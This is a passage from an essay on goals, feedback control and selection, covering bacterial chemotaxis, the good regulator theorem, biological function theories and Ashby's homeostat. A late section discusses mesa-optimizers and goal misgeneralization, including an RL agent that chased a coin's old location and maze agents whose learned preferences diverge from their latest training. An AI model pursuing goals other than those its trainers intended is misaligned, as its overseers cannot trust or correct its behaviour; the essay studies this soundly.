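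The fast part of the mechanism runs from the receptors to the motors. The receptors are attached to an enzyme, CheA, which transfers phosphate groups to a protein called CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate group, or phosphorylated CheY, binds to the motors that turn the flagella, the cell's propellers, and makes the cell tumble. When an attractant, a substance that cells swim toward, binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active. A rise in attractant therefore lowers the amount of phosphorylated CheY, and the cell keeps running.

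On its own, this link would almost stop the cell from tumbling wherever attractant was plentiful. Two enzymes prevent this: CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes them. CheA also phosphorylates CheB, which makes CheB remove methyl groups faster. When attractant lowers CheA's activity, CheB slows down while CheR continues to add methyl groups. These accumulate, and CheA's activity returns to its original level.

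Let *a* be the activity of the receptors and their CheA, *L* the concentration of attractant, and *m* the average level of methylation. Then

*a* = *G*(*L*, *m*) and d*m*/d*t* = *F*(*a*).

The function *G* decreases with attractant and increases with methylation, *m*. It describes the nearly immediate response, whereas *m* changes slowly. The function *F* is positive when activity is below *a*₀, zero at *a*₀, and negative above it.

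At rest, methylation has stopped changing, so *F*(*a*) = 0 and the activity must be *a*₀. This condition does not include the concentration *L*, so adding attractant does not change the resting activity. It raises the resting level of methylation to the one that makes *G*(*L*, *m*) equal to *a*₀. Near *a*₀, the rate *F*(*a*) is roughly proportional to *a*₀ − *a*, so methylation adds up the error over time, just as the furnace's correction does.

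Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, gave a simple form for *F*. Suppose CheR always adds tags at the same rate, *r*, and CheB removes them only from active receptors. Let *b* be CheB's top speed and *h* the activity at which it works at half that speed. Then

*F*(*a*) = *r* − *ba*/(*h* + *a*), which gives *a*₀ = *hr*/(*b* − *r*).

With *r* = 1, *b* = 3 and *h* = 1 in arbitrary units, the resting activity is 0.5. A cell with 50% more CheR has an *r* of 1.5 and a resting activity of 1. So the set point depends on the amount of CheR but not on the attractant.

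The derivation assumes that the rate of methylation depends on activity alone. *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* specifies that the methylation level and the attractant may affect the rate only through activity. Barkai and Leibler met this condition by assuming that CheR has more receptors available than it can handle, so it works at full speed whatever their state. This is plausible, since Biocircuits cites a count of only about one CheR molecule for every twenty signaling complexes. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* gives another version of the model, in which CheR acts only on inactive receptors. Its rate then falls as activity rises, while CheB's rate increases, so the two rates are equal at only one level of activity.

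If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, the condition would fail, because the rate of removal would depend on how many tagged receptors were inactive. That number varies with the attractant, so the resting activity would too. The condition also fails in some real cells. *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* reports experiments on a strain with only one type of receptor, in which methylation slowed sharply as the number of tags rose. *E. coli* therefore comes close to the ideal integral controller only under some conditions.

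The set point in this loop is a level of activity inside the cell, not a concentration of sugar. A fully adapted cell therefore tumbles equally often in any uniform broth, rich or poor. To find food, the cell needs a second loop through its surroundings, in which swimming changes the concentration at its receptors and the receptors change how long it swims. Dufour, Fu and colleagues point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2014) that this second loop can keep the sensor away from its resting state while the cell navigates.

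The lag of an integral controller explains how the two loops work together. While a cell swims up a gradient, methylation must keep rising to match the attractant. It rises only while *F*(*a*) is above zero, which means activity is below *a*₀. The cell therefore tumbles less while conditions improve, and its tumbling returns to normal when the improvement stops. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the controller as a differentiator, a device that responds to the rate of change, combined with a filter that removes fast noise.

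### Testing the mechanism

Earlier models could also return activity to its resting level, but only if the cell had exactly the right amounts of each enzyme. To see how much their own model depended on such tuning, Barkai and Leibler took a version that adapted almost perfectly and made more than 6,000 variants by randomly altering its rate constants and enzyme concentrations. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, over 80% of the variants still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. The time they took to adapt varied much more.

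Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living cells by changing the concentrations of the network's proteins. Biocircuits describes how they engineered bacteria so that a chemical, IPTG, controlled how much of the enzyme CheR the cells made. They recorded the cells' tumbling under a microscope before and after adding enough attractant to saturate the receptors. From these recordings they measured the resting tumbling frequency, how long the cells took to return to it, and how closely they returned to it.

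The resting behavior and the adaptation time varied strongly with protein levels, but the precision of the return did not. This agrees with the formula for *a*₀, which contains the activity of CheR but not the concentration of attractant. It counts against the finely tuned models, which predict that a change in CheR would make the return less precise. The result also helps explain why genetically identical bacteria behave differently, since each cell contains few CheR molecules and the number varies by chance. Barkai and Leibler's model predicts that adaptation time and resting tumbling frequency should therefore vary together from cell to cell, a correlation that earlier experiments had found.

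Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed mathematically that Barkai and Leibler's model has integral control in its structure, a feature it shares with engineered controllers. They also argued that any system must contain some form of integral control to adapt perfectly and keep doing so when its parts vary.

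A cell at rest has the same activity at every concentration of attractant, but it needs a different number of methyl tags at each one. That number therefore cannot be set from its present activity alone. The cell could measure the attractant by a separate route and set the number of tags to match, but the two routes would have to agree exactly at every concentration, and a change in protein levels would upset the match. An accumulated record of past errors avoids this difficulty, because the cell keeps adding or removing tags until the error is gone.

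### What the good regulator theorem proves

When a cell is at rest, an observer who knew *G* and *a*₀ could work out the concentration of attractant outside it from the methylation level, *m*. Similarly, the correction in an integral thermostat equals the disturbance, so it shows how cold the weather is. This suggests that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls, an idea that control theorists have developed as the internal model principle. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) describes the principle as a set of conditions that are sufficient for such models to exist but apply only to certain classes of regulation problem.

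Conant and Ashby titled their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," which is a much broader claim than the result they proved. In their setup, a system takes a state *S* at random, a regulator responds with an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. They called a regulator optimal if it made the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how widely the outcomes vary, as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so *R* is a function of *S*.

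The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state with different actions, which lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the action that leads to the more common outcome, the outcomes would vary less, so it is not optimal. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, in which the regulator responds to one of them by tossing a coin. Five-sixths of the outcomes are the same and one-sixth are different, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to the more common outcome instead of tossing a coin, every outcome would be the same and the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex.

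Conant and Ashby's theorem does not prove that every good regulator is a model. They acknowledged that more complex regulators may do just as well without being models. A function of *S* can also be constant. If the same action produces the best outcome in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action, and its behavior contains no information about the system. Low entropy does not guarantee a desirable outcome either, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet the criterion. The theorem also does not mention memory, prediction or internal representation, which most people would expect in a model. The proof is sound, but it gives no reason to think that a bacterium or a brain must build a model of the world in the ordinary sense.

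Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a more general result using a different idea of a model. They began with an agent, its environment and a set of acceptable combinations of their states. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then assign to each state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in this set. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information.

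Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open by being there. It has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one belief. Virgo and colleagues conclude that their theorem is no reason to design every controller by building a model first. The model also depends partly on the observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent and what it is trying to do, so a different observer could assign other goals and beliefs to the same system.

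### Can feedback define a goal?

Rosenblueth and colleagues hoped that feedback would make the idea of a goal precise, and critics have tested their definition with awkward cases. The simplest is a marble in a bowl. Near the bottom, the force pulling it back is proportional to its distance from the center, as in proportional control. A steady wind would hold the marble slightly off center, as a steady disturbance keeps a heated room off its target temperature.

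One reply is that the marble has no separate parts that control it. In a heated room, we can break the thermometer and leave the furnace working, or turn the dial and leave both as they were. Sommerhoff and Nagel capture this difference by requiring that the compensating variables be able to vary independently. Rosenblueth and colleagues could also exclude the marble, because they counted behavior as active only if the object itself supplies the energy, and the energy that returns the marble comes from the push that moved it up the side. These replies work for the marble, but they make the account depend on how a system is built, whereas the 1943 essay aimed to classify behavior from inputs and outputs alone.

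Richard Taylor in 1950 and Israel Scheffler in 1959 also objected that a system can pursue a goal that does not exist. A cat may wait beside an empty mousehole, and people have spent years looking for the fountain of youth. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a certain relation to another object or event, and they required signals from the goal, which an absent mouse cannot send.

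The account can meet this objection if the goal is a state the system is organized to reach, rather than an object. If a thermostat is set to 30 degrees in a house with a weak furnace, the house will never reach 30, but the furnace will run continuously because the thermometer keeps reading less than that. The error signal requires only a present reading and a stored reference. The cat is more complicated because its reference must somehow specify a mouse. The theory of feedback does not explain how a brain state can do that, though the problem hardly arises for a bacterium or a kidney.

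Scheffler also asked how to tell which of several end states is the goal. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, but it also keeps the metal strip in its sensor at a certain curve. Experimenters can separate the two by warming the strip with a lamp. The room then goes cold while the strip keeps its curve, so the loop controls the curve. The lamp experiments on plankton separated light from oxygen in the same way.

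This test shows that in *E. coli* the inner loop controls receptor activity, and the outer loop leads the cell toward whatever activates its receptors in the right way, including some substances that do not feed it. Neither loop measures nourishment, so if the cell's goal is to find food, something other than the feedback must make that its goal. Virgo and colleagues would let the observer choose which goal to attribute to the cell. The lamp test shows that this choice is not completely free, because only some descriptions predict what the system will do when two variables that usually change together stop doing so.

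The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1992 that accounts of this kind leave out value, because a goal must be good for something. In one of his examples, a stick floating down a stream gets caught against a rock and creates a backwash that keeps it pinned there. The stick stays in place because it creates the backwash, but nobody would say that it is there in order to create it. Bedau explains that staying pinned does the stick no good, whereas an organism benefits when it builds a nest, as a bird does, or turns toward the light, as a plant does.

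The stick is a better objection to Wright's formula than to the feedback account, because it has no sensor, comparator or effector. A working controller that benefits nothing is a harder case for the feedback account. Suppose a heater in an abandoned laboratory keeps a pebble at exactly 40 degrees. It compensates for drafts and reaches 40 degrees from any starting temperature, so it passes every test of persistence and plasticity. On Bedau's view, it no longer has a goal, unless the purposes of the people who built it still count.

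Defenders of Nagel would say that it does. In 1977, Nagel called his position the "system-property" view because it treats goal-directedness as a property of how a system is organized, regardless of anyone's intentions or who benefits. Christopher Boorse, who also devised the example of the leaking hose, defended a similar approach in 2002. He based biological functions on contributions to goals, without assuming that the goals are good. In 2020, Jonathan Lee and Daniel McShea proposed measuring persistence and plasticity directly in experiments. If these properties come in degrees, we can give the marble a low score without having to draw a sharp line between it and the bacterium.

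Harmful goals also favor Nagel's side. A torpedo destroys itself when it hits its target, and an addict may pursue a drug very flexibly while it ruins their health. Bedau could answer that the hit is good for the navy that fired the torpedo and that the drug seems good to the addict. But the first answer depends on what outsiders intend, and the second applies only to creatures that can judge what is good for them. It is simpler to say that both systems have goals and that having a goal does not guarantee a benefit.

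A weakness of the feedback account is that it would give no reason to say anything had gone wrong if a loop steered a bacterium toward poisonous sugar, because the loop would be working correctly.

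## How the history of selection and the working of control fit together, and where they come apart

To predict whether a bacterium will swim toward a poisonous sugar, we need to know the state of its receptors and motors and what is in the water around it. Once we know this, knowing its ancestry doesn't improve the prediction. Two cells in the same state and surroundings are equally likely to tumble in the next second, even if selection shaped one over a billion years and an accident assembled the other.

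Philosophers call this relation screening off. In given surroundings, a present structure *S* screens off a history *H* from a behavior *B* if

P(*B* | *S*, *H*) = P(*B* | *S*).

If a system's history affects its behavior only through the structure it left behind, then once we know that structure, learning the history does not change the probability of the behavior.

In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard (2002) object to the selected-effect theory on grounds similar to those van Hateren raises with Swampman. They argue that if functions depend on ancestry, having one makes no causal difference to an organism, and they consider this a good reason to define functions another way. They accept explanations that cite distant causes, and they concede that we can learn a great deal about how an organism works now from its history.

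The argument limits what history can add to a prediction, but it doesn't limit history's role in explanation. If we have a house's wiring diagram, the electrician's reasons don't help us predict which lamp a switch will light, but they do explain why the switch is next to the door. The distant past can also still be a cause even when a later state screens it off. The cell's complete state one second ago screens off its state an hour ago, but that doesn't mean the events of an hour ago had no effects.

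Even for prediction, the argument needs a complete description of the structure, which biologists rarely have. Suppose a biologist has confirmed that two cultures of *E. coli* have a sugar receptor but has not tested whether it still controls the motor. One culture comes from a lineage that had to find its food, and the connection works in 99% of such lineages. The other comes from a lineage that spent thousands of generations in a stirred flask, where steering is useless, and the connection still works in only 60% of those lineages. Until the biologist tests the connection, the history affects the forecast, which is a 99% chance that the connection works in the first culture and a 60% chance in the second.

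A description can also be too coarse. If we move two cells with identical proteins, one from a rich broth and one from a poor broth, into a broth of intermediate richness, the cell from the rich broth will tumble more for a while and the other will tumble less. We can't predict this difference from a wiring diagram, but we can predict it from the cells' recent histories, because each cell still has the number of methyl tags that suited its old surroundings. If we add the tags to the description, the histories become irrelevant again.

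A system's history of selection is useful for prediction when it is easier to learn than the system's structure, but for wild organisms it often isn't. Amundson and Lauder, in *Function without purpose* (1994), argue that biologists can almost never identify how selection acted on a particular structure in the past.

### Selection as a way of keeping what exists

So far, selection has explained origins and feedback has explained persistence. But selection also preserves what it has built, because mutation keeps breaking it.

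Suppose that one bacterium in 100,000 is born with a new mutation that disables its steering loop, and that such cells leave 5% fewer descendants. Mutation adds broken loops as fast as selection removes them when their share of the population is 0.00001/0.05, or one cell in 5,000. If food then becomes equally plentiful everywhere, steering no longer helps, and selection stops removing the mutants. After *t* generations, the share of cells with a working loop is roughly e^(−0.00001*t*), so half the population will have lost the loop after about 69,000 generations.

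In 1994, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defined function in terms of recent selection. On this "modern history" view, as Schwartz (1999) describes it in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, a part has the function of doing F if it belongs to a family of parts copied from one another in living systems, and if it exists now partly because earlier members of the family contributed to fitness in the recent past by doing F. The older selected-effect theory differs in allowing selection at any time to confer a function.

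One reason for the change is that a trait's current function may differ from the effect it was first selected for. Feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, bones because they stored phosphates, and the organs some eels use to stun prey because they helped the eels sense it. Biologists also treat a trait's current function and its evolutionary history as separate topics, and a definition of function based on the trait's origins mixes the two.

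The philosopher Paul Griffiths added the case of vestigial traits. Selection once favored the eyes of a cave animal's ancestors for seeing, so the older theory implies that the animal's shrunken eyes still have that function, but biologists say they have none. Griffiths also proposed that "recent" must cover a period long enough for a useless trait to have decayed noticeably, given the population's size and how often mutations damage the trait.

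Cavefish show what happens when selection stops protecting a trait. The Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, has sighted populations in rivers and blind populations in caves, and the two can interbreed. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* (2017) traces one explanation for the blindness to Darwin, who thought that cave animals lost their eyes through disuse. The modern version is that mutations that damage sight accumulate in the dark because selection no longer removes them. But mutation alone would take a long time to blind a whole population, and many blind populations also receive immigrants carrying genes for working eyes.

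The rival explanation is that selection favors blindness in caves. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, review the evidence for two ways this could happen. First, losing eyes could save energy. The saving probably does not come during development, because cavefish embryos start to build eyes, which then degenerate. But neural tissue uses a lot of energy, and measurements of its metabolic rate suggest that an adult fish saves a substantial amount by not having eyes. Second, selection could favor a gene for some other benefit, such as improving another sense, and the gene could reduce the eyes as a side effect.

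Culver and colleagues conclude that neutral mutation and selection most likely both contribute to eye loss in caves, and they criticize most tests for looking for only one of the two. On either explanation, river fish keep their eyes because fish that see poorly do worse in rivers. But if selection helped to remove the eyes in caves, the speed of their loss does not measure how strongly selection had been protecting them.

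Schwartz argues that a useful trait can also last without any recent selection for its use. There may have been no heritable variation for selection to act on, or selection may have removed the variants for another reason. For example, chicks whose feathers are poor for flight might die of cold before they try to fly, so selection would have maintained the feathers for warmth rather than flight. Researchers who disabled the *Syk* gene in mice to study its role in immune cells found that most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because blood vessels need the gene too.

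Schwartz therefore proposes that a trait has the function of doing F if selection favored it for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and if doing F has recently helped its bearers survive and reproduce. This is the better definition of function, since biologists can often see that hearts are useful without knowing whether any recent mutants had defective hearts. But usefulness alone does not preserve a trait. If mutants keep appearing, selection must remove them, and if none appear, the trait persists because organisms copy it accurately.

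### Control as a source of new behavior

Feedback control can likewise find a new way to correct errors when the old one fails. In the late 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat that did this.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swung away from its central position, its unit sent a current to the other units, which moved their magnets. Depending on the settings of the connections, the currents either opposed any disturbance and returned all four magnets to the center, or amplified the disturbance and made the magnets swing further out.

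A stepping switch on each unit controlled some of these settings. Each switch had 25 positions, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the center, a relay moved that unit's switch to its next position, and kept moving it until the magnet came back.

In one test, Ashby connected a single homeostat unit to itself and then reversed the connection, so that the current drove the magnet away from the center. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When Ashby reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth brought the magnet back. An ordinary autopilot with its controls connected backward would keep rolling an aircraft further over. If the aircraft stayed in the air long enough, a homeostat in the autopilot's place would change its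 own connections until it found a set that leveled the wings.

*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes the homeostat's design as a double feedback loop. The inner loop corrects small disturbances. The outer loop monitors "essential variables", which stand for conditions that an organism must keep within limits to survive, and changes the inner loop at random when one of them goes out of bounds. Ashby called this ultrastability. An introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) compares the random changes to mutations in evolution.

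The comparison is good because the homeostat tries variants and keeps one according to its effects, which is selection within a single lifetime. But a control loop starts the search when something goes wrong and ends it when the magnets settle. An explanation of how the machine came to correct errors as it now does must therefore mention both selection and control. Ashby himself chose the standard of success, a 45-degree limit, and the search produced only a new way of staying within it.

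Animals that learn by trial and error follow a similar pattern. The psychologist O. H. Mowrer put a rat in a box with a pedal that turned off electric shocks from the metal floor. The rat jumped, squealed, ran about and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. The rat had an advantage over the homeostat because it carried what it had learned from one trial to the next. The homeostat kept only its latest settings, so it had to search again if an old problem returned.

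Blind search also becomes impractical in a large system unless it can keep partial successes. Suppose 20 switches each have two positions, only one of which is right. A machine that resets them all at random until every one is right will need about a million tries on average. If each switch stays fixed once it is right, the machine needs about two tries per switch. Cumulative selection has the same advantage when it builds a control loop.

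Selection and control can each explain either how something arose or how it lasts:

| | How something new arises | How something existing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mutation and selection build a steering loop in a population of bacteria | Selection removes bacteria with broken loops, and river fish that see poorly |
| Control | A homeostat changes its connections until its magnets settle | *E. coli* returns its receptors to their resting activity after each change in attractant |

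The top row covers traits that arise or last in a population, and the bottom row covers states or ways of behaving that arise or last in one individual. Selection explains why most of a bacterium's relatives have a working control loop, but it does not help the bacterium when its own loop breaks.

### When the goal differs from the benefit

A control loop can steer an organism toward something that does not benefit it. Selection favors the loop for its effects on the organism's descendants, but the loop responds only to what its sensor detects. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that mutants of *E. coli* that could not metabolize the sugar galactose still swam toward it. Normal cells also swim toward α-methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles the amino acid aspartate but does not feed them. The receptors respond to a molecule's shape, whether or not the cell can use the molecule.

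An evolutionary trap is biologists' term for a change in the environment that makes a once reliable cue lead animals into bad choices. Mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt because it polarizes light much as water does. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose color and rows of small glass bumps resemble a female's wing cases. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that they had put four bottles on open ground. Two had attracted beetles within half an hour, and in all six males mounted bottles. The beetles did not leave until the researchers pulled them off.

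The males' persistence suggests that their control system was working normally. Its target was a shiny brown surface with bumps of a certain kind, and the bottle matched it well. Selection had favored the behavior because, before there were bottles, such surfaces belonged to females. So the behavior's selected-effect function is mating, but its goal, the state the control loop drives toward, is contact with a certain kind of surface. Experiments that separate the two, like the lamp experiments on plankton, can show which one the animal follows.

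Selection often leaves a gap of this kind because closing it would itself reduce reproduction. Suppose that checking each potential mate more carefully would reduce an animal's offspring by 2%, while mistakes reduce a less careful animal's offspring by only 1%. Selection will favor the less careful animal. If decoys then become so common that mistakes reduce its offspring by 10%, careful checking would be better, but animals with the less careful rule will still follow it. The population can improve only if some of its members inherit a better rule or can learn one.

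The gap also limits what we can infer in either direction. If we know only that selection favored a behavior because it led to food, we cannot tell whether the animal is following a smell, a color or the food itself. Knowing only that a cell swims toward α-methylaspartate is likewise not enough to work out what benefit, if any, its ancestors got from doing so.

### Comparing many candidates and steering a single course

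The theory of agents draws its own distinction between selection and control. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) starts from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski argues that "space of possibilities" means two different things.

Demski uses "selection" for a process that can produce any of the candidates, get feedback on how good each one is, and output the best it has found. An example is a program that tests thousands of wing shapes in simulation and outputs the best one. A bad shape wastes only computing time and does not make the next shape worse. This sense of "selection" is broader than natural selection, since the candidates may never exist outside a computer.

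Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It cannot try a thousand flights and keep the best, because it makes only one flight, and every turn affects which turns it can make later. To say how well the missile steers, we have to imagine other flights it could have made and decide which ones to compare with the real one, such as a straight flight or a flight with random turns. For the wing program, we can simply compare its output with shapes drawn at random from the same set.

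The boundary between selection and control is hard to draw exactly. The accuracy of the feedback doesn't distinguish them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and the usual method of training neural networks counts as selection although its feedback is noisy. Demski also considers whether selection is optimization in which only the final result matters, whereas in control every step counts. This distinction comes closest to working, but natural selection tests living organisms as it goes along, and Demski still wants to call it selection. A gambler learning which slot machine pays best is also hard to classify, because every machine remains available, as in selection, but each bad choice costs money, as in control. A homeostat flying an aircraft is in the gambler's position, because it has to try its settings on the only aircraft it has.

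One reader objected that natural selection is a poor example of Demski's category of selection. It can only modify organisms that already exist, and how well a variant does depends on which others are around, so earlier results change later ones. A later reviewer doubted that we can learn much about behavior from the distinction between selection and control, since a robot built on one principle can imitate a robot built on another.

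Many systems also contain both selection and control. A chess program is a controller in a real game, because it cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible continuations. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis, each of which suits some systems better than others, but admits to still being somewhat confused about the issue. On this reading, the distinction survives most of the objections. We can treat a lineage of bacteria as a series of candidates that natural selection sorts, and one bacterium as a controller with a single life, without deciding which description is the real one.

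### Goals that arise in training

Demski wrote the essay in reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Training is selection in Demski's sense, and it can produce a controller whose aim differs from what its trainers intended, much as evolution produced beetles that try to mate with bottles. Hubinger and colleagues counted a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search.

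Demski agrees about the bottle cap but objects that the definition also excludes much more capable things. A plant pursues complicated ends in a changing environment without any obvious internal search. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its turns from a formula, without comparing alternatives. A trained system of this kind could also steer effectively toward a bad outcome, though Demski thinks it would not do so by planning a betrayal.

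One of the paper's co-authors replied that systems that search probably behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. Given a strange input, a system that searches will still look for whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller without search is more likely to just stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and accepted that a definition based on behavior would be useful, because the behavior causes the harm.

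Experiments with trained agents bear on this disagreement. In reinforcement learning, a program strengthens whatever tendencies in an agent lead to reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The report calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent drew the wrong general lesson from its training. It distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the trainers reward the wrong thing.

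The researchers observed the agent taking a route that ended where the coin used to be. We can only infer that its goal was to reach that place, since other goals, such as moving in a certain direction until something blocks the way, might predict the same route. Definitions do not yet settle such cases. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), an influential definition from 2022 counts a policy as misgeneralizing if having a goal explains its behavior better than having none and if it earns little of the intended reward, but does not specify how little.

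In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the problem more systematically. Their agents moved through small mazes in search of an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Each agent trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. Brown and Young then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which object the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

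The training had not required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. Brown and Young scored the objects separately for each agent, so that the agent should choose the higher-scoring object in a pair more often. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually mattered more than color. After training on the second object, the agents still favored features of the first, even when the second object lacked those features.

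To explain these patterns, Brown and Young modeled each agent with ten numbers, one for each of the four colors and six shapes in the study, two of which appeared only in the tests. In a simplified version of the model, all the numbers start at zero, and training on an object raises the values of its color and shape equally until they add up to a fixed target, say 4. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and cross a value of 2. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so red rises to 3 and ring only to 1. The red ring is now worth 4, but the red cross is worth 5. With that one-point difference, a modeled agent that sees both will choose the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the red ring. The trainers would not see this preference in mazes without a red cross.

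Brown and Young call these numbers "values", but they observed only choices. The model's success shows that a few numbers can summarize the choices well, not that the network stores those numbers or wants anything. The study is also limited to one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

Brown and Young's study still counts against the idea that controllers without search tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. Their agents had no built-in search procedure but pursued new objects in a fairly orderly way. This evidence is only suggestive, because training could in principle have produced some form of search inside the networks, and Brown and Young did not look for one.

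The agents are also a clear case of history helping with prediction because the structure is hard to read. Each network has about 4.8 million parameters, and these screen off the training completely, since two agents with the same parameters would behave the same way in the same maze. But nobody can yet tell from the parameters that an agent prefers crosses to rings, whereas the record of its training is short and easy to read. When Brown and Young gave their model only the last stage of that record, its predictions got worse, but it did almost as well as the full model when they gave it both stages without their order.

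## What sustains the control itself: the organism's own organization or its surroundings

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees for years, but when its contacts corrode, somebody has to repair it. The proteins that steer *E. coli* also break down, but the cell keeps making new ones, using food that its steering helped it reach. Feedback explains how working sensors and motors keep a cell on course, but not why the cell still has them. Some philosophers look for the answer in how the organism's parts maintain one another. Others think the guidance comes from the organism's surroundings, and that looking inside the organism misses its source.

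### How the parts of an organism maintain one another

The organizational account of function, which Mossio and colleagues defend, looks for what sustains control within the organism. Later versions distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a flow or transformation of matter and energy, such as the movement of blood or a chemical reaction. A constraint is a structure that shapes a process but hardly changes in the time the process takes. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent study of the approach, gives the example of the heart and blood vessels, which shape the flow of blood. Whether something is a constraint depends on the time scale. Over a day, the skin acts as a constraint by limiting how much heat and water the body loses, but over a month its material is replaced, so on that scale it is the product of processes that other constraints shape. A system has organizational closure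 if its constraints form a network in which each depends on others and helps to maintain them.

During a single beat, the heart's walls and valves drive blood in one direction and are left almost unchanged. Some of that blood carries oxygen and amino acids through the coronary arteries to the heart muscle. Over the following weeks, the muscle cells use these supplies to replace their old proteins. The blood carries oxygen only because the diaphragm draws air into the lungs, and the diaphragm is a muscle that needs blood too. These organs are part of a network that is closed in the sense that its parts maintain one another, although food, water and air keep passing through it.

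Tonight's heartbeats help to maintain the heart that will pump blood next week, so no effect has to come before its cause. This explanation involves only one body and none of its ancestors. Even Swampman's heart, which lightning assembled, would soon have a function, once the blood it pumped had begun to keep it alive.

Mossio and colleagues turn the pattern into a definition. A part of a system has a function if three conditions hold:

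- The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
- That organization produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces several distinct structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Oxygen, food and gravity fail the second condition because the organism does not make them. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional. The third condition excludes the candle flame. A flame keeps itself going by vaporizing wax, staying hot enough to burn and creating an air current that brings in oxygen. But all its chemistry feeds into a single structure, so it has no separate parts with separate jobs. In a cell, the membrane keeps molecules concentrated, while DNA serves as a template for proteins that the cell must keep replacing.

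The definition also supplies a standard that the feedback account lacks. A self-maintaining system must do certain things to keep existing, and Mossio and colleagues treat these requirements as the norms for its activity. A loop that steers a bacterium toward poison fails by this standard even if its sensor and motor work perfectly. However, the standard is conditional, since it covers only what a cell must do if it is to last. Van Hateren's objection still applies to anyone who concludes that lasting is good for the cell.

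Under Wright's formula, holding up spectacles is not a function of noses. The definition from Mossio and colleagues is more generous. They say that a nose's primary function is to warm and humidify air, but that holding up spectacles may be a secondary function. Good eyesight can help keep a person alive, and the person's body keeps the nose alive. They treat the sound of the heart similarly, since a doctor may use it to detect a disease. Heart sounds have helped keep some hearts beating, so this seems acceptable in an account of what sustains a part, though it would be a poor account of why hearts exist.

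An organism with closure alone would be fragile, because each part depends on the others and the failure of one can bring down the rest. Recent versions of the account therefore add regulatory constraints, which respond to a change by altering what other parts do. *E. coli*, for example, makes the enzymes that digest lactose mainly when lactose is present and better sugars are scarce. Under closure, the other parts maintain the regulators, which let the network survive changes that would otherwise break it.

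Regulation also makes it harder to say what an organism maintains. A tadpole breaks down its gills and tail and grows lungs and legs, so its goal cannot be to keep its present organization. James DiFrisco and Mossio proposed in 2020 that an organism's organization may change completely, as long as an unbroken causal process links each self-maintaining stage to the next.

### Deacon's model of a self-repairing system

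Nobody can yet trace the whole network of dependence in a bacterium, so *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) studies the principle in a simpler case, a hypothetical particle called the autogen. The autogen joins two self-organizing processes, each of which would soon run down on its own.

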